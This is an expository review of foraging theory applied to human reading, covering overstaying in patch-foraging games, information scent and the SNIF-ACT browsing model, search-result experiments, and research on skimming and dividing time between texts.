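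Students may also have lingered over hard letter sets because it takes longer to be sure that a hard set is exhausted. Payne and colleagues tested this with 24 students who searched grids of letters for hidden words while a counter showed how many remained. Giving-up times were still longer in the harder grid. Wilke and colleagues object to the letter-set experiments on different grounds: a break often makes an anagram easier, so switching may have been worthwhile whatever the rate of finds.

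The students seemed to pay little attention to how easy the other puzzle was, but this may not hold when people can plan where to go next. In *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021) used a few sites that refilled at different speeds. The model that best explained when people left a site included both the average rate and the rewards available at the other sites.

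### Resources and time limits together

A time limit changes the problem because there may not be enough time to visit every patch. In *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) studied this with a video game. Thirty-four people steered an astronaut around four areas, each with five treasure boxes. Successive boxes held 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 coins in a rich area and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in a poor one. Players knew whether all four areas were rich or only two, but not which two. They had 25 or 50 seconds of foraging per round. Reaching the next box in the same area took about 3.4 seconds, compared with 6.1 for the first box in a new area.

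Players were more likely to leave a rich area when all the others were rich too, as one would expect from the theorem, and less likely to leave when they had more time. The effect of time makes sense because 50 seconds is enough to take the best boxes from several areas and some of the poorer ones, but 25 seconds is not. The number of coins they collected before leaving also varied with the conditions, so they were not using a single fixed target.

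Simonelli and colleagues compared each player with a computed ideal player who moved at the same speed. The number of coins players collected did not differ significantly from the ideal in the short rounds, but was lower in the long rounds. When some areas were poor, players left a rich first area too early and a poor one too late.

This looks like a general pull towards average behaviour, but part of it may come from the experiment's design. The ideal player opened all five boxes when the round was long and the first area was rich, and only one when the round was short and the first area was poor. Players could not open a sixth box or undo opening the first. Inconsistent choices would therefore show up as leaving rich areas early and poor areas late, even if players had no bias.

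### Why people stay too long

Staying longer than the theorem predicts is usually called overharvesting or overstaying. In the fishing game, 96 of the 100 players stayed too long on average. They typically stayed 168 seconds in nearly even ponds, when 100 was best, and 207 seconds in clumped ponds with the longer journey, when 65 was best. Across the four conditions, players caught between 72% and 86% of what the ideal policy would have caught. They would have caught more by leaving each pond after a well-chosen fixed time.

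According to Simonelli and colleagues, Constantino and Daw (2015), in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, found the same tendency in a virtual foraging task, where people responded to the richness of the environment in the right direction but still overstayed. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* describes overharvesting as almost ubiquitous in animal studies. Exceptions include the astronaut players, who left rich areas too early. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, which compared 52 people with 18 gerbils on similar tasks, cautions that a pattern of leaving found in one kind of experiment may not appear in others.

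Some explanations treat overstaying as an error, and the best developed of these is impatience. The next find usually comes sooner in the current patch than in a new one, even if the new patch would be better over several minutes. Hutchinson and colleagues calculated that players who cared only about minimizing the wait for the next fish would stay between 133 and 188 seconds across the four conditions. This is much closer to the observed 168 to 207 seconds than the ideal stays were. But such players should still leave evenly stocked ponds sooner after each catch, which people did not do, and the researchers called the evidence only suggestive. The rat experiments support impatience more directly, because the rats showed similar preferences for sooner rewards when foraging and when choosing between a small early reward and a larger late one.

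Overstaying could also be a sensible precaution for someone with a poor sense of time. In the earlier example of a 10-point document with two minutes between documents, the best stay was 2.29 minutes. Leaving a minute too early lowers the average rate by about 9%, compared with only 4% for leaving a minute too late, so a reader who can't time departures well should aim a little late. This precaution can't explain why anglers stayed three times as long as they should have and lost more than a quarter of their possible catch.

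Harhen and Bornstein (2023), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning*, argue that overstaying can be rational for someone still learning what the environment contains. In their task, players travelled between planets and mined them for gems. The forager in their model infers from experience what kinds of patch exist, and the less certain it is, the less weight it gives to future rewards. Leaving means giving up a known reward now for uncertain ones later, so an uncertain forager stays longer. The players' responses to richness and to changes in the environment were consistent with this model. Harhen, Hartley and Bornstein (2024) later gave the task to 252 people aged 8 to 25.

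If uncertainty causes overstaying, people should overstay less as they learn, and to some extent they do. After 45 minutes of fishing, players were 1.6 times as likely to leave a pond at any given moment as they had been after 15 minutes. In the astronaut game, people opened fewer boxes in the first area as the 40 rounds went on. But people who had made a mistake might also correct it with practice, so this trend does not show which explanation is right. A better test would be to tell players exactly what the other patches hold, which would remove their uncertainty about the environment but not their impatience.

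Fear of the session ending is unlikely to have caused players to overstay in the fishing game. Hutchinson and colleagues calculated that, for this fear to explain the behavior, players would have had to expect a 50% chance of interruption within 14 to 36 seconds. Impatience and uncertainty remain more credible causes, and both could affect the same person.

### From counting fish to reading

In the laboratory task closest to reading, the gain is information. Barack, Bakkour and colleagues (2023), in *Visuospatial information foraging describes search behavior in learning latent environmental features*, had 42 people uncover tiles on a five-by-five grid to reveal one of five hidden shapes, which they had not seen beforehand. The researchers measured the information in each tile by how much it changed the probabilities of the possible shapes. After searching neighbouring tiles, people tended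 to jump to another part of the grid when the latest tile had given less information than average. People whose choices fitted this pattern better also learned the shapes faster. Their jumps did not show the same pattern for the points they had just earned.

This suggests that people can respond to a falling rate of information as well as to a falling rate of fish or coins. The evidence is limited because the pattern came from an exploratory analysis and jumping took hardly any longer than choosing an adjacent tile. The pattern also depended on tiles that turned out to be empty, and finding an empty tile is a good reason to look elsewhere under any stopping rule.

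A tile is either filled or empty, but a sentence can be slightly useful, or become useful only when a later sentence explains it. Readers therefore have no count of finds, which makes a fixed-number rule implausible for most reading. Rules based on timing are less affected, because readers need only a sense of how long it has been since they last found anything worthwhile. The anglers relied on that sense even with an exact count in front of them. A reader might also stop because the text no longer seems good enough, without registering separate finds.

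Stopping rules are harder to tell apart in reading, because researchers usually see when a reader leaves but not what the reader found. An evaluator who leaves an answer after 90 seconds might have reached a fixed time limit, found a fifth useful point or lost patience after a dull paragraph. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask readers to mark useful points, or have other people judge beforehand how useful each paragraph is for the same task.

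They could then change the timing of a single point. In the invented richer answer, moving the fourth point from 75 to 65 seconds would keep the giving-up-time reader reading until 150 seconds instead of 70. Readers using the other three rules would leave at the same time as before.

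## Information scent and how readers judge unread text

A giving-up-time rule uses only what a reader has already found. But readers also respond to information scent, the cues in headings, links, summaries and opening sentences that let them estimate how useful the rest of a text will be.

Scent differs from both the value of the material, which depends on what the text contains and what the reader needs, and the gain the reader has already made. Suppose an evaluator has found 7 useful points in the first half of an answer. The second half holds 3 more and would take two minutes to read, but its headings look dull, so the evaluator expects only 1. If the evaluator's average rate is 1 point a minute, reading on would be worthwhile, because the second half yields 1.5 points a minute. But the evaluator stops reading, because the expected rate is only 0.5. The 7 points already gained matter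 only as evidence of what the rest may be like.

Scent therefore gives readers an estimate of the future gain that the look-ahead version of the leaving rule assumes they know.

### Computing scent from word associations

Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, calculate scent from the words in a cue, such as a link label, and the words in the reader's goal. In their account, reading a cue word activates related words in memory, a process psychologists call spreading activation. The more activation reaches the words in the goal, the more useful the reader expects the material behind the cue to be. For a label *L*, the activation of goal word *i* is

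*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ *S*ⱼᵢ

where the sum runs over the words *j* in the label. *B*ᵢ is the goal word's background activation, which Fu and Pirolli set to zero because it is the same for every label. *W*ⱼ is the attention the reader gives to cue word *j*, and *S*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the association between the two words. This strength is very close to a standard measure called pointwise mutual information:

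*S*ⱼᵢ ≈ ln [P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) P(*j*))]

The fraction is how many times more often the two words occur near each other than they would by chance. If they occur together only as often as chance predicts, the strength is zero. The label's scent is the total activation of all the goal words, Σᵢ *A*ᵢ.

Suppose a user asks about the risks of taking ibuprofen, so the goal words are "ibuprofen" and "risk". A model's answer has two sections, headed "Kidney damage" and "Practical considerations". The co-occurrence figures below are invented.

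| Heading word | Times chance, with "ibuprofen" | Times chance, with "risk" | Sum of the two logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| kidney | 20 | 3 | 4.09 |
| damage | 2 | 4 | 2.08 |
| practical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| considerations | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |

If every heading word has a weight of 1, "Kidney damage" has a scent of 6.17 and "Practical considerations" a scent of 0.69.

Fu and Pirolli assume that people usually choose the option with the most scent, but not always. The probability of choosing option *n* is

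Pr(*n*) = *e*^(IS(*n*)/*τ*) / Σⱼ *e*^(IS(*j*)/*τ*)

where IS is the scent and *τ* sets how random the choice is. With *τ* = 1, the value they used, the odds in the example are 240 to 1 in favour of "Kidney damage". With the much smaller attention weights in their simulations, the odds would be only about 3 to 2. The order of the two headings is the same either way, so the model's ranking of cues is more secure than its probabilities.

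Those weights follow the formula *W*ⱼ = 0.1*e*^(−0.2*n*). Fu and Pirolli define *n* as the number of words in the label, but they also say that total attention levels off as labels get longer, which is true only if *n* is each word's position in the label. On that reading, the tenth word of a heading counts about a sixth as much as the first.

Fu and Pirolli estimated the association strengths from large collections of documents instead of fitting them to the behaviour of the people they studied, which partly answers Pierce and Ollason's complaint about adjustable models. But the associations are averages, and a doctor and a fourteen-year-old would connect different words with "kidney". Fu and Pirolli acknowledge that scent may need to be calculated separately for groups with different knowledge.

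### How SNIF-ACT chooses links and leaves pages

SNIF-ACT is a computer simulation of a person browsing a website for a particular piece of information. In the first version, the simulated user scores every link on a page before choosing one. In the second, SNIF-ACT 2.0, the simulated user scores links one at a time, from left to right and top to bottom. After each link, the simulated user can read the next link, click the best link so far, or go back to the previous page.

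Each option has a utility, *U*, which starts at zero and changes with every link. If the user had already scored *N* links on the page before the latest one, the new utilities are:

- **Read the next link:** (old *U* + scent of the latest link) / (1 + *N*)
- **Click the best link so far:** (old *U* + scent of the best link) / (1 + *k* + *N*)
- **Go back:** mean scent of the previous pages − mean scent of the links seen on this page − cost of going back

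Fu and Pirolli set both *k* and the cost of going back to 5. The choice formula above then turns the utilities into probabilities, with *U* in place of scent.

They illustrate the process with an imaginary page whose first five links have scents of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. All later links also have a scent of 2, and the previous pages averaged 10. The equations give the following probabilities for a user still on the page.

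| Links scored | Read the next link | Click the best link | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 4 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 5 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| 9 | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| 12 | 17% | 27% | 55% |

At first the user almost always reads on. The utility of reading on then drops quickly, because the scents are falling and the divisor, which represents the time it takes to evaluate more links, is growing. Clicking keeps its utility for longer because the best link, with a scent of 10, still counts in full. Each weak link lowers the page's mean scent, and by the ninth link the page looks so much worse than the previous ones that the user is most likely to go back.

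The go-back rule resembles the marginal value theorem because the user leaves when the current page looks worse than the alternative by enough to justify the effort of moving. But the rule compares expectations rather than rates of gain, and it uses recently visited pages instead of a long-run average. The user can therefore leave a page without finding anything on it or waiting a set time.

### How well the simulation matches people

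Fu and Pirolli tested the first version on four people, who each looked for a shop that sold a set of film posters and for the date of a comedy show. Of the 91 links they followed, 19 had the highest calculated scent on their page and 15 the second highest. The mean scent of pages fell just before people left a site, but there were so few departures that the drop was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.56). Fu and Pirolli still based the go-back rule on this drop, so the next set of data was the more important test.

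That set came from 74 people who looked for answers on either Yahoo's help pages or PARC's internal website, without using the sites' search boxes. Each site had eight tasks, and 590 sessions were usable in total. The table shows *R*², the share of the variation in people's choices that each model accounts for.

| Model and behaviour | Yahoo help pages | PARC website |
|---|---|---|
| SNIF-ACT 2.0, links clicked | 0.91 | 0.69 |
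| SNIF-ACT 1.0, links clicked | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Link position alone, links clicked | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| SNIF-ACT 2.0, going back | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Scent predicted clicks much better than position did, and combining the two gave the best predictions. The first version often chose links that people ignored, and 14 of 19 such links were near the bottom of the page. People seem to have settled for a reasonably good link near the top instead of looking for the best one.

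These fits are impressive, but the test was lenient. Whenever the simulated user chose a different page from the real one, Fu and Pirolli put the simulation back on the real user's path. They also left out the least-visited 30% of pages and adjusted *k* to fit the data. The go-back result depends on only 141 decisions to go back.

A stricter test let the simulation browse freely. In four of the PARC tasks, neither the participants nor SNIF-ACT 2.0 found the target page, but the first version found it in 7% to 24% of runs. On easier tasks, SNIF-ACT 2.0 usually succeeded less often than people did. For example, it found PARC's holiday schedule in 63% of runs, while 94% of people found it. SNIF-ACT 2.0 predicts which tasks are hard better than it predicts how many people will succeed.

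A simpler rule than SNIF-ACT's may work nearly as well. In MESA, a model that Miller and Remington published in 2004, the simulated user clicks the first link whose relevance exceeds a threshold. If no link does, the user usually scans the page again with a lower threshold. According to Fu and Pirolli, MESA accounted for 79% of the variation in people's navigation times, although people had to rate the relevance of its links by hand. Readers clearly respond to scent, but they may not combine it the way SNIF-ACT's equations describe.

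### Changing the scent of search results

Experiments provide more direct evidence, because researchers can change the cues and see whether people leave sooner. Wu, Kelly and Sud (2014), in *Using Information Scent and Need for Cognition to Understand Online Search Behavior*, gave university employees what looked like an ordinary search engine. Whatever people typed, each of their first three searches in a task returned a page of ten results the researchers had prepared. In half of the tasks, only the first one, three or five results were relevant.

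When only one result was relevant, people left without opening anything 41.9% of the time. With three relevant results the figure was 12.8%, and with five it was 1.6%. People also spent longer on pages with more relevant results, averaging 128 seconds when there were five and 62 seconds when there was one. These times are harder to interpret because pages with more relevant results offer both more scent and more to read. The abandonment figures measure scent more directly, because people who left without opening a result could judge only by the titles and extracts on the screen.

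The remaining tasks separated scent from quantity even better, because every page had four relevant results but their positions varied. When the first two results were relevant, people abandoned the page 10% to 12% of the time, depending on where the other two were. When the relevant results were in fourth to seventh place, people abandoned the page 20.2% of the time, more often than they abandoned a page with only three relevant results, all at the top.

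In interviews afterwards, some people said they had started a new search because the remaining results looked unrelated to their question, and others because a new search was easier than going to the next page. The second reason fits the theorem, since leaving a patch earlier is worthwhile when it takes less time to reach another. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking went on to further pages of results less often.

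In *Using Information Scent to Understand Mobile and Desktop Web Search Behavior*, Ong, Järvelin and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 72 students, half on laptops and half on phones. This time people could save a result without opening it, and the researchers controlled only the first search in each task. As the number of relevant results rose from one to five, the share of people who neither opened nor saved anything fell from 39% to 17% on laptops and from 28% to 11% on phones. Neither fall was statistically significant, but with about 36 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

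In this experiment, the position of the relevant results mattered less than their number. The phone screen showed only three results at a time, so when the relevant ones were fourth to seventh, people saw nothing useful until they scrolled. Yet only 19% gave up on the page, compared with 22% on laptops, where all four relevant results were visible from the start. A poor beginning makes some people leave, but most look further, at least when scrolling takes only a moment.

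Wu and colleagues made sure that each extract showed clearly whether the page behind it was relevant, and 98% of the pages people opened were relevant. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond to accurate cues about individual results, but not how they respond to misleading extracts.

### Cues inside a document

The same idea applies within one document if each section is treated as a patch and its heading as a link label. According to Fu and Pirolli, Blackmon and colleagues found in 2005 that people scanned the headings on a web page to find the part closest to their goal. When one heading had a strong scent, people tended to concentrate on the links beneath it and ignore the rest of the page. SNIF-ACT can't reproduce this behaviour because it evaluates links in order and has no representation of page layout.

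Cues also affect how people read individual words. In *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*, Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements of 32 people as they read edited Wikipedia articles. The researchers showed each of 160 target words either in blue, like a link, or in black. Participants read the first twenty articles for comprehension and skimmed the other twenty.

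When reading for comprehension, people skipped about half of the target words whatever their colour. When skimming, they still skipped about half of the blue words but about two thirds of the black ones. They also processed the black words less thoroughly. People normally look longer at rare words than at common ones, because rare words take more work to recognise. Skimmers looked at rare blue words 20 milliseconds longer than at common ones, but for black words the difference was only 1 millisecond.

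The difference in skipping did not appear in a second experiment, which used 32 other people and working links. Fitzsimmons and colleagues think this was probably because they counted only words in sentences people had started to read. Skimmers again spent longer on blue words than on black. The effect of links on depth of processing is therefore better established than their effect on skipping.

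The researchers, rather than the articles' writers, chose which target words would be blue, so the colour didn't indicate a word's importance. It still changed how thoroughly skimmers read the word. Bold text might have a similar effect. Fitzsimmons and colleagues cite earlier studies in which typographical signals drew readers' attention and often improved their memory of the marked text. An evaluator who skims a model's answer may therefore give most attention to the bold text.

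The first sentence of a paragraph can also work as a label that gives readers some idea of the rest, and a summary can do the same for a whole answer. It is reasonable to extend the theory of scent to both, but the search and hyperlink experiments did not vary either one.

How much these cues help also depends on how a person reads. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* notes that sighted people can use headings, lists and formatting to skim, while people who use screen readers have to go through the content in order. A heading halfway down an answer can draw in a sighted evaluator at once, but someone listening may stop before reaching it.

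### When scent and value come apart

Scent, as Fu and Pirolli calculate it, measures whether a text is on the right topic, not whether it is correct. "Ibuprofen is safe for daily use" and "Ibuprofen is not safe for daily use" have almost the same scent, because "not" appears in text on every topic and so is only weakly associated with any particular word. This matters a great deal to an evaluator checking for errors, though little to somebody looking for a holiday schedule.

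When an answer has a confident opening and a faulty argument below it, the prediction of whether an evaluator will reach the fault depends on the evaluator's goal. An evaluator who wants useful points may take the confidence as a sign that more will follow, read on and come across the fault. One who is looking for errors may take it as a sign that there are none, and stop. For example, if the rest of the answer takes four minutes to read and the evaluator averages 2 points a minute elsewhere, reading on means giving up 8 points. If finding an error is worth 20 points, reading on is worthwhile only if the chance of finding one is above 40%. An evaluator whose estimate of that chance fell from 50% to 30% after the opening would stop. This is an inference from the general idea of scent. SNIF-ACT has no measure of confidence, and the search experiments varied the relevance of results, not their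 tone.

There is more evidence that readers may miss an important caveat under a dull heading. Suppose a section headed "Practical considerations" warns that ibuprofen can be dangerous alongside some blood-pressure tablets. Its scent of 0.69 would rank it below "Kidney damage", even if it were the most valuable section in the answer. Blackmon's finding suggests that readers drawn to the stronger heading might never look at the other one. Wu and colleagues' results also show that weak cues at the top of a page can make some people leave before they reach useful material below. However, both findings come from people choosing links, and an evaluator with the whole answer on the screen can check a dull section with very little effort.

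*Finding the Signal in the Noise* describes a real forum thread about an email program in which an early post offered a possible solution, but crucial caveats appeared only after several posts on unrelated topics. The example doesn't show how many readers miss caveats placed this way.

An answer's summary might also leave out an error that appears in the body. Evaluators who have read the summary have two reasons to stop there, because they already know the main points and have seen no sign of a problem further down. The prediction that they will stop is also an inference, and SNIF-ACT's formula accounts for neither reason. The goal words stay the same however much the reader has learned, so a paragraph that repeats the summary scores as highly as one that adds something new. To predict when people stop after a summary, the formula would need to include what they already know.

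Readers can learn from a misleading cue only if they find out that it misled them. An evaluator who opens a section with an attractive heading and finds nothing useful learns to be wary of similar headings. But if the evaluator skips a dull-looking section that contains an important caveat, they have no reason to treat the next dull heading differently unless somebody else checks the answer and reports what they missed.

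## How readers divide limited time within and between texts

Headings and summaries give a reader some idea of a text in advance, but not every text has them. A student with fifteen minutes and four articles on the same subject, labelled only with their authors' names, has to open them to find out which are worth the time. Stephen Payne, who helped test Green's rule with word puzzles, also studied with several colleagues how people divide their time in this situation.

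### Satisficing and sampling

Reader and Payne described two strategies for dividing time between texts in 2007. A reader who samples looks briefly at every text, compares them, and then goes back to the best one or two. A reader who satisfices reads each text for as long as it stays above a threshold of acceptability, then moves on to the next without comparing them. Herbert Simon had described satisficing in 1956 as a way of making a single decision, such as whether to accept an offer on a house, whereas a satisficing reader decides repeatedly whether to keep reading.

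A satisficer leaves a text when its rate of return falls below a threshold, much as a reader who follows the marginal value theorem leaves when it falls below the average rate. But the reader who follows the theorem needs to know what other texts yield on average, while the satisficer needs only the threshold. If the threshold equals the average rate and the text's rate of return only declines, both readers leave at the same moment.

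Sampling and satisficing should produce different patterns of page visits. With fifteen minutes and four texts, a sampler might spend one minute on each text and then return to the second for the remaining eleven. A satisficer might spend six minutes on the first, five on the second, one on the third and three on the last, and never go back. *Adaptive browsing* (Wilkinson, Reader and Payne, 2012) classified people as samplers if they opened every text in the first third of their time, and as satisficers if their longest visit to each text was their first.

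The definitions are useful but imperfect. A reader who spends one minute on each of three texts and the remaining twelve on the fourth meets both definitions. A reader can also count as a satisficer without using a threshold, by giving every text the same amount of time whatever it contains. To show that people use a threshold, researchers also need evidence that the time readers spend depends on the text.

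### Four texts about the heart

Reader and Payne gave people four online texts about the human heart, each about 1,500 words long, and either 7 or 15 minutes to study them before writing a short essay. The easiest text came from a children's book and the hardest from a medical school book. Reading all four at 240 words a minute would have taken about 25 minutes.

Satisficing was much more common than sampling. People who already knew more about the heart spent more of their time on the harder texts, although they could judge difficulty only from the texts themselves.

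In a second experiment, Reader and Payne added a short outline of each text, and sampling became the most common strategy. The outlines presumably made the texts seem easier to judge before reading. The change of strategy did not affect how much people learned.

In most visits to a text, people went through all four of its pages in order. Someone who gave up on a page usually went to the next page of the same text, not to a different text, so Reader and Payne concluded that people were judging a page or something smaller.

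### Less time and harder questions

A difficult text may teach a reader more in the end, but it takes longer to understand, and the reader may run out of time first. Readers should therefore favour easier texts when they have less time. But Reader and Payne found that people with 15 minutes preferred the easiest text more strongly than people with 7 minutes did. Wilkinson and colleagues suspected that seven minutes was too short for any preference to emerge, so they tried longer sessions.

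Their first experiment had 64 participants, of whom they analysed 60. Half the participants had the four heart texts, and half had those four plus another at each level of difficulty. Some had 15 minutes to read. Others had to read for at least 30 minutes and could continue for up to 45, but stopped after 31 on average. The menu showed only authors' names and page numbers, and everyone expected a test of short factual questions. The table shows the average share of reading time spent on each text.

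| Texts | 15 minutes | 30 to 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest of four | 40% | 26% |
| Hardest of four | 11% | 17% |
| Each of the two easiest of eight | 16% | 9% |
| Each of the two hardest of eight | 10% | 16% |

Preferences shifted in the predicted direction with both four and eight texts. Forty-six of the 60 people satisficed, four sampled and ten fitted neither definition, although most of those ten treated most texts as a satisficer would. When Wilkinson and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the satisficers' first visits, the easiest of the four texts still took 40% of the time in the short session and 23% in the long one, so people could favour easier texts without comparing them first.

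The result for four texts may also have arisen because many people in the long session finished the easiest text and moved on. People spent about eight minutes on that text in the long session and six in the short one, and reading 1,600 words takes only six or seven minutes. The result for eight texts is harder to explain this way, because people spent less than three minutes on average on each easy text in either session. Their time on each hard text rose from about one and a half minutes in the short session to five in the long one.

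In the second experiment, Wilkinson and colleagues had twenty-four people study the four original texts, half expecting easy questions and half expecting difficult ones. Those expecting easy questions spent 43% of their time on the easiest text and 9% on the hardest. Those expecting difficult questions spent 21% on the easiest and 19% on the hardest. How much time a text was worth evidently depended on what the reader needed it for, as Pirolli and Card had argued. Six of the twelve people preparing for difficult questions sampled, compared with three of the other twelve, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

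Wilkinson and colleagues call these shifts adaptive because they match what a sensible reader would do. The test scores do not independently support that claim. In the first experiment, people with twice as long to read scored no better than the others, and the researchers acknowledged that the test might not have captured everything people could learn.

### What readers monitor

None of these experiments measured the quality that is supposed to fall below the threshold. *Age Differences in Search During Self-Regulated Learning* (Chin, 2016) came closer, in five studies with 180 participants. Chin varied how much new information texts contained and how much they overlapped with other texts on the same topic, and asked participants to rate how much was new and how easy the texts were to read. People left a topic when they felt they were learning less. They judged this mainly by how much seemed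 new, but ease of reading mattered more when time was limited.

Ease can be a poor guide to learning. Chin describes an experiment from 2003 in which people memorised pairs of words by imagining a picture that linked them. They expected to remember a pair better when the picture came to mind quickly, but this speed was unrelated to what they later remembered. If reading works similarly, someone in a hurry might stay with a text because it reads smoothly while learning little from it.

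### Skimming one long document

Readers face the same problem within a single document when they don't have time to finish it. Earlier research gave little reason to think that skimming helps, because in several experiments faster reading reduced memory for important and unimportant points by about the same amount. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) thought that the comparisons were hard to interpret and that the texts, many only a few hundred words long, might have been too short. They instead held reading time constant and asked whether people learned more by skimming a whole document or by reading part of it normally.

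They adapted two *Scientific American* articles of a little over 3,000 words each, one on hypnosis and one on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and divided each into 11 pages with headings. Participants had just over five minutes per article, enough to read about 40% of it at 240 words a minute. Each of the four experiments had 32 students, who skimmed one article and read part of the other.

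Afterwards the students judged whether 54 statements were true or false according to the article. A third of the statements concerned ideas that other students had rated as important, a third concerned less important details and a third required an inference. Duggan and Payne measured accuracy with a standard statistic:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true statements a student calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements the student calls true. The function *z* converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A student who calls every statement true earns no credit, because the two rates are equal and *d*′ is zero. The table shows average scores for important ideas.

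| Experiment | What the other readers could see | Skimming | Reading part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First or second half of the article | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| 2 | First half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| 2 | Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| 3A | Half of the topics, with few links between pages | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 3B | Half of the topics, with more links | 1.44 | 1.05 |

Skimming gave a clear advantage for important ideas in Experiments 1 and 3B, but no reliable advantage for details or inferences in any experiment.

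In Experiment 2, Duggan and Payne gave some readers a text with half of every paragraph covered by rows of the letter X. These readers saw part of every topic but could not choose which part. Skimmers did not do significantly better. Duggan and Payne concluded that skimming helps mainly because it spreads attention across the whole document, and less because skimmers pick out the best passages. If so, reading an arbitrary half of each paragraph would give most of the benefit.

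That conclusion is plausible, but the skimmers scored slightly higher, and an experiment with 32 people could have missed a modest benefit from choosing well. The design also limited that benefit, because Duggan and Payne adjusted where they split some paragraphs so that both halves contained equal numbers of important statements. Readers of the first halves therefore had no more of the tested material than readers of the second halves. First-half readers might have done much better with a text whose writer always put the main point first.

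Experiments 3A and 3B arranged the pages like a website, with a home page, four topic pages and further pages below them. In 3A, readers had to go back up through pages they had already seen to change topic. In 3B, the pages within each topic were linked to one another and to the start of the next topic. Skimmers in 3A revisited pages about seven times on average, compared with once in Experiment 1, and no longer had an advantage over people who read half the topics. The extra steps added to the between-patch time and used up some of the five minutes.

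Duggan and Payne attribute the difference to navigation, but they compared skimmers with other readers only within experiments 3A and 3B, not between them. Part of the difference came from the people who read half the topics, who scored 1.22 in 3A and 1.05 in 3B. An earlier experiment of theirs does support the idea that the effort of reaching a text affects how people read it. People who had to click a button to see a page of instructions read more at each visit than people who could see the page all the time, as the marginal value theorem predicts.

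Skimming also made people more willing to call statements true in Experiments 1 and 3A. In Experiment 1, skimmers accepted 70% of the true statements about details and 40% of the false ones, while people who had read half the article accepted 61% and 32%. Skimmers were therefore not much better at telling true statements from false ones. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may think they understand a text better than they do. People who had read half the article may also have been more cautious because they knew they had not seen the rest. This would explain why there was no such difference in Experiment 2, where the other readers had access to part of every paragraph, but not why there was none in Experiment 3B.

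### Where skimmers spent their time

When skimming the articles in Experiment 1, readers opened about nine of the eleven pages on average, and 31 of the 32 went through them in order, apart from return visits. They spent longer on early pages than on late ones. In Experiment 2, eye-tracking data from 28 students showed that skimmers also spent longer on the upper paragraphs of a page and on the first half of each paragraph.

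Duggan and Payne see this as evidence that readers satisfice, treating each paragraph as a patch. A satisficer starts every paragraph but leaves most of them early because they fall below the threshold, so the first halves get more time than the second halves.

The preference for early pages is weaker evidence, because people who run out of time spend less of it on the last pages whatever rule they use. The students who read half of the article at their normal pace also spent less time on later pages. *One page of text*, an eye-tracking study from 2018, found that people who skimmed single-page texts spread their time more evenly over the page than people who read normally. The preference for upper paragraphs may therefore depend on having a long document and a deadline.

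The preference for the first halves of paragraphs is more informative, but a simpler rule could also produce it. Someone who read two sentences of every paragraph and then moved on would show the same preference without monitoring anything, whereas a satisficer should stay longer in a paragraph that starts well.

In *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne (2011) analysed the same eye movements further and found that skimmers directed their attention to the most important information and that this improved their memory of the text. The two-sentence rule would produce this result only if the important information came at the start of paragraphs. The finding is compatible with Experiment 2, because skimmers could gain something from choosing well and still do only about as well as people who read half of every paragraph.

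Skimmers may be less selective than careful readers. In *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance*, a 2022 study, people generally spent longer on sentences rated more important, but this difference was smaller when they skimmed than when they read for comprehension.

The eye movements also led Duggan and Payne to think that skimmers tended to glance over the whole page before they settled down to read, rather than simply reading until they were bored. On their first pass over a paragraph, skimmers spent an average of less than 4 milliseconds per word in the first half and less than 2 in the second, far too little to read it. If skimmers do glance over the page first, people may use something like sampling within a page and satisficing as they move through the document.

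### Nested patches

A document contains pages, a page contains paragraphs, and a reader can stay in or leave any of them. Duggan and Payne call these nested patches. A threshold for leaving a paragraph explains why people stop in the middle of one, but not why they would read the fourth paragraph on a page less thoroughly than the first.

One explanation is that returns diminish at every level. Any paragraph may reveal the gist of its section, so later paragraphs add less. Writers also tend to put important material early. A reader who applied the same threshold for stopping throughout would therefore leave later paragraphs sooner.

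The other explanation is that readers judge several levels at once. A disappointing paragraph also lowers the reader's opinion of the page and the document. Duggan and Payne suggest that the reader might then raise the threshold for the paragraphs that follow. Suppose the threshold starts at 2 useful points a minute and rises to 3 after two dull paragraphs. The reader would keep reading a paragraph that yields 2.5 points a minute if it came first, but abandon it if it came third. Researchers could test this by moving a paragraph around a document and checking whether people read it for longer after good paragraphs than after dull ones.

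The marginal value theorem can lead to the opposite prediction. If a reader has only one document, a run of dull paragraphs lowers the rate of gain they can expect from the rest of it, so they should become less choosy about which paragraphs to keep reading. If they can switch to another document, the dull paragraphs are a reason to leave the whole document early. Duggan and Payne's students had only one article at a time, so they could not switch.

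### Why time pressure should raise the threshold

Duggan and Payne proposed that when readers have little time for a lot of text, they set a higher threshold for how informative a passage must be, and so stay only with very informative ones. A reader with a lower threshold would accept less informative text, stay longer in each paragraph and cover less of the document.

Having less time also raises the threshold in the earlier example of two documents worth 10 and 5 points. With four minutes to divide between them, the evaluator should leave each document when its marginal rate falls to 1.3 points a minute. With only two minutes, the evaluator should spend about 1.69 minutes on the richer document and 0.31 on the poorer, leaving each when its marginal rate falls to about 2.1 points a minute, which is more than 50% higher.

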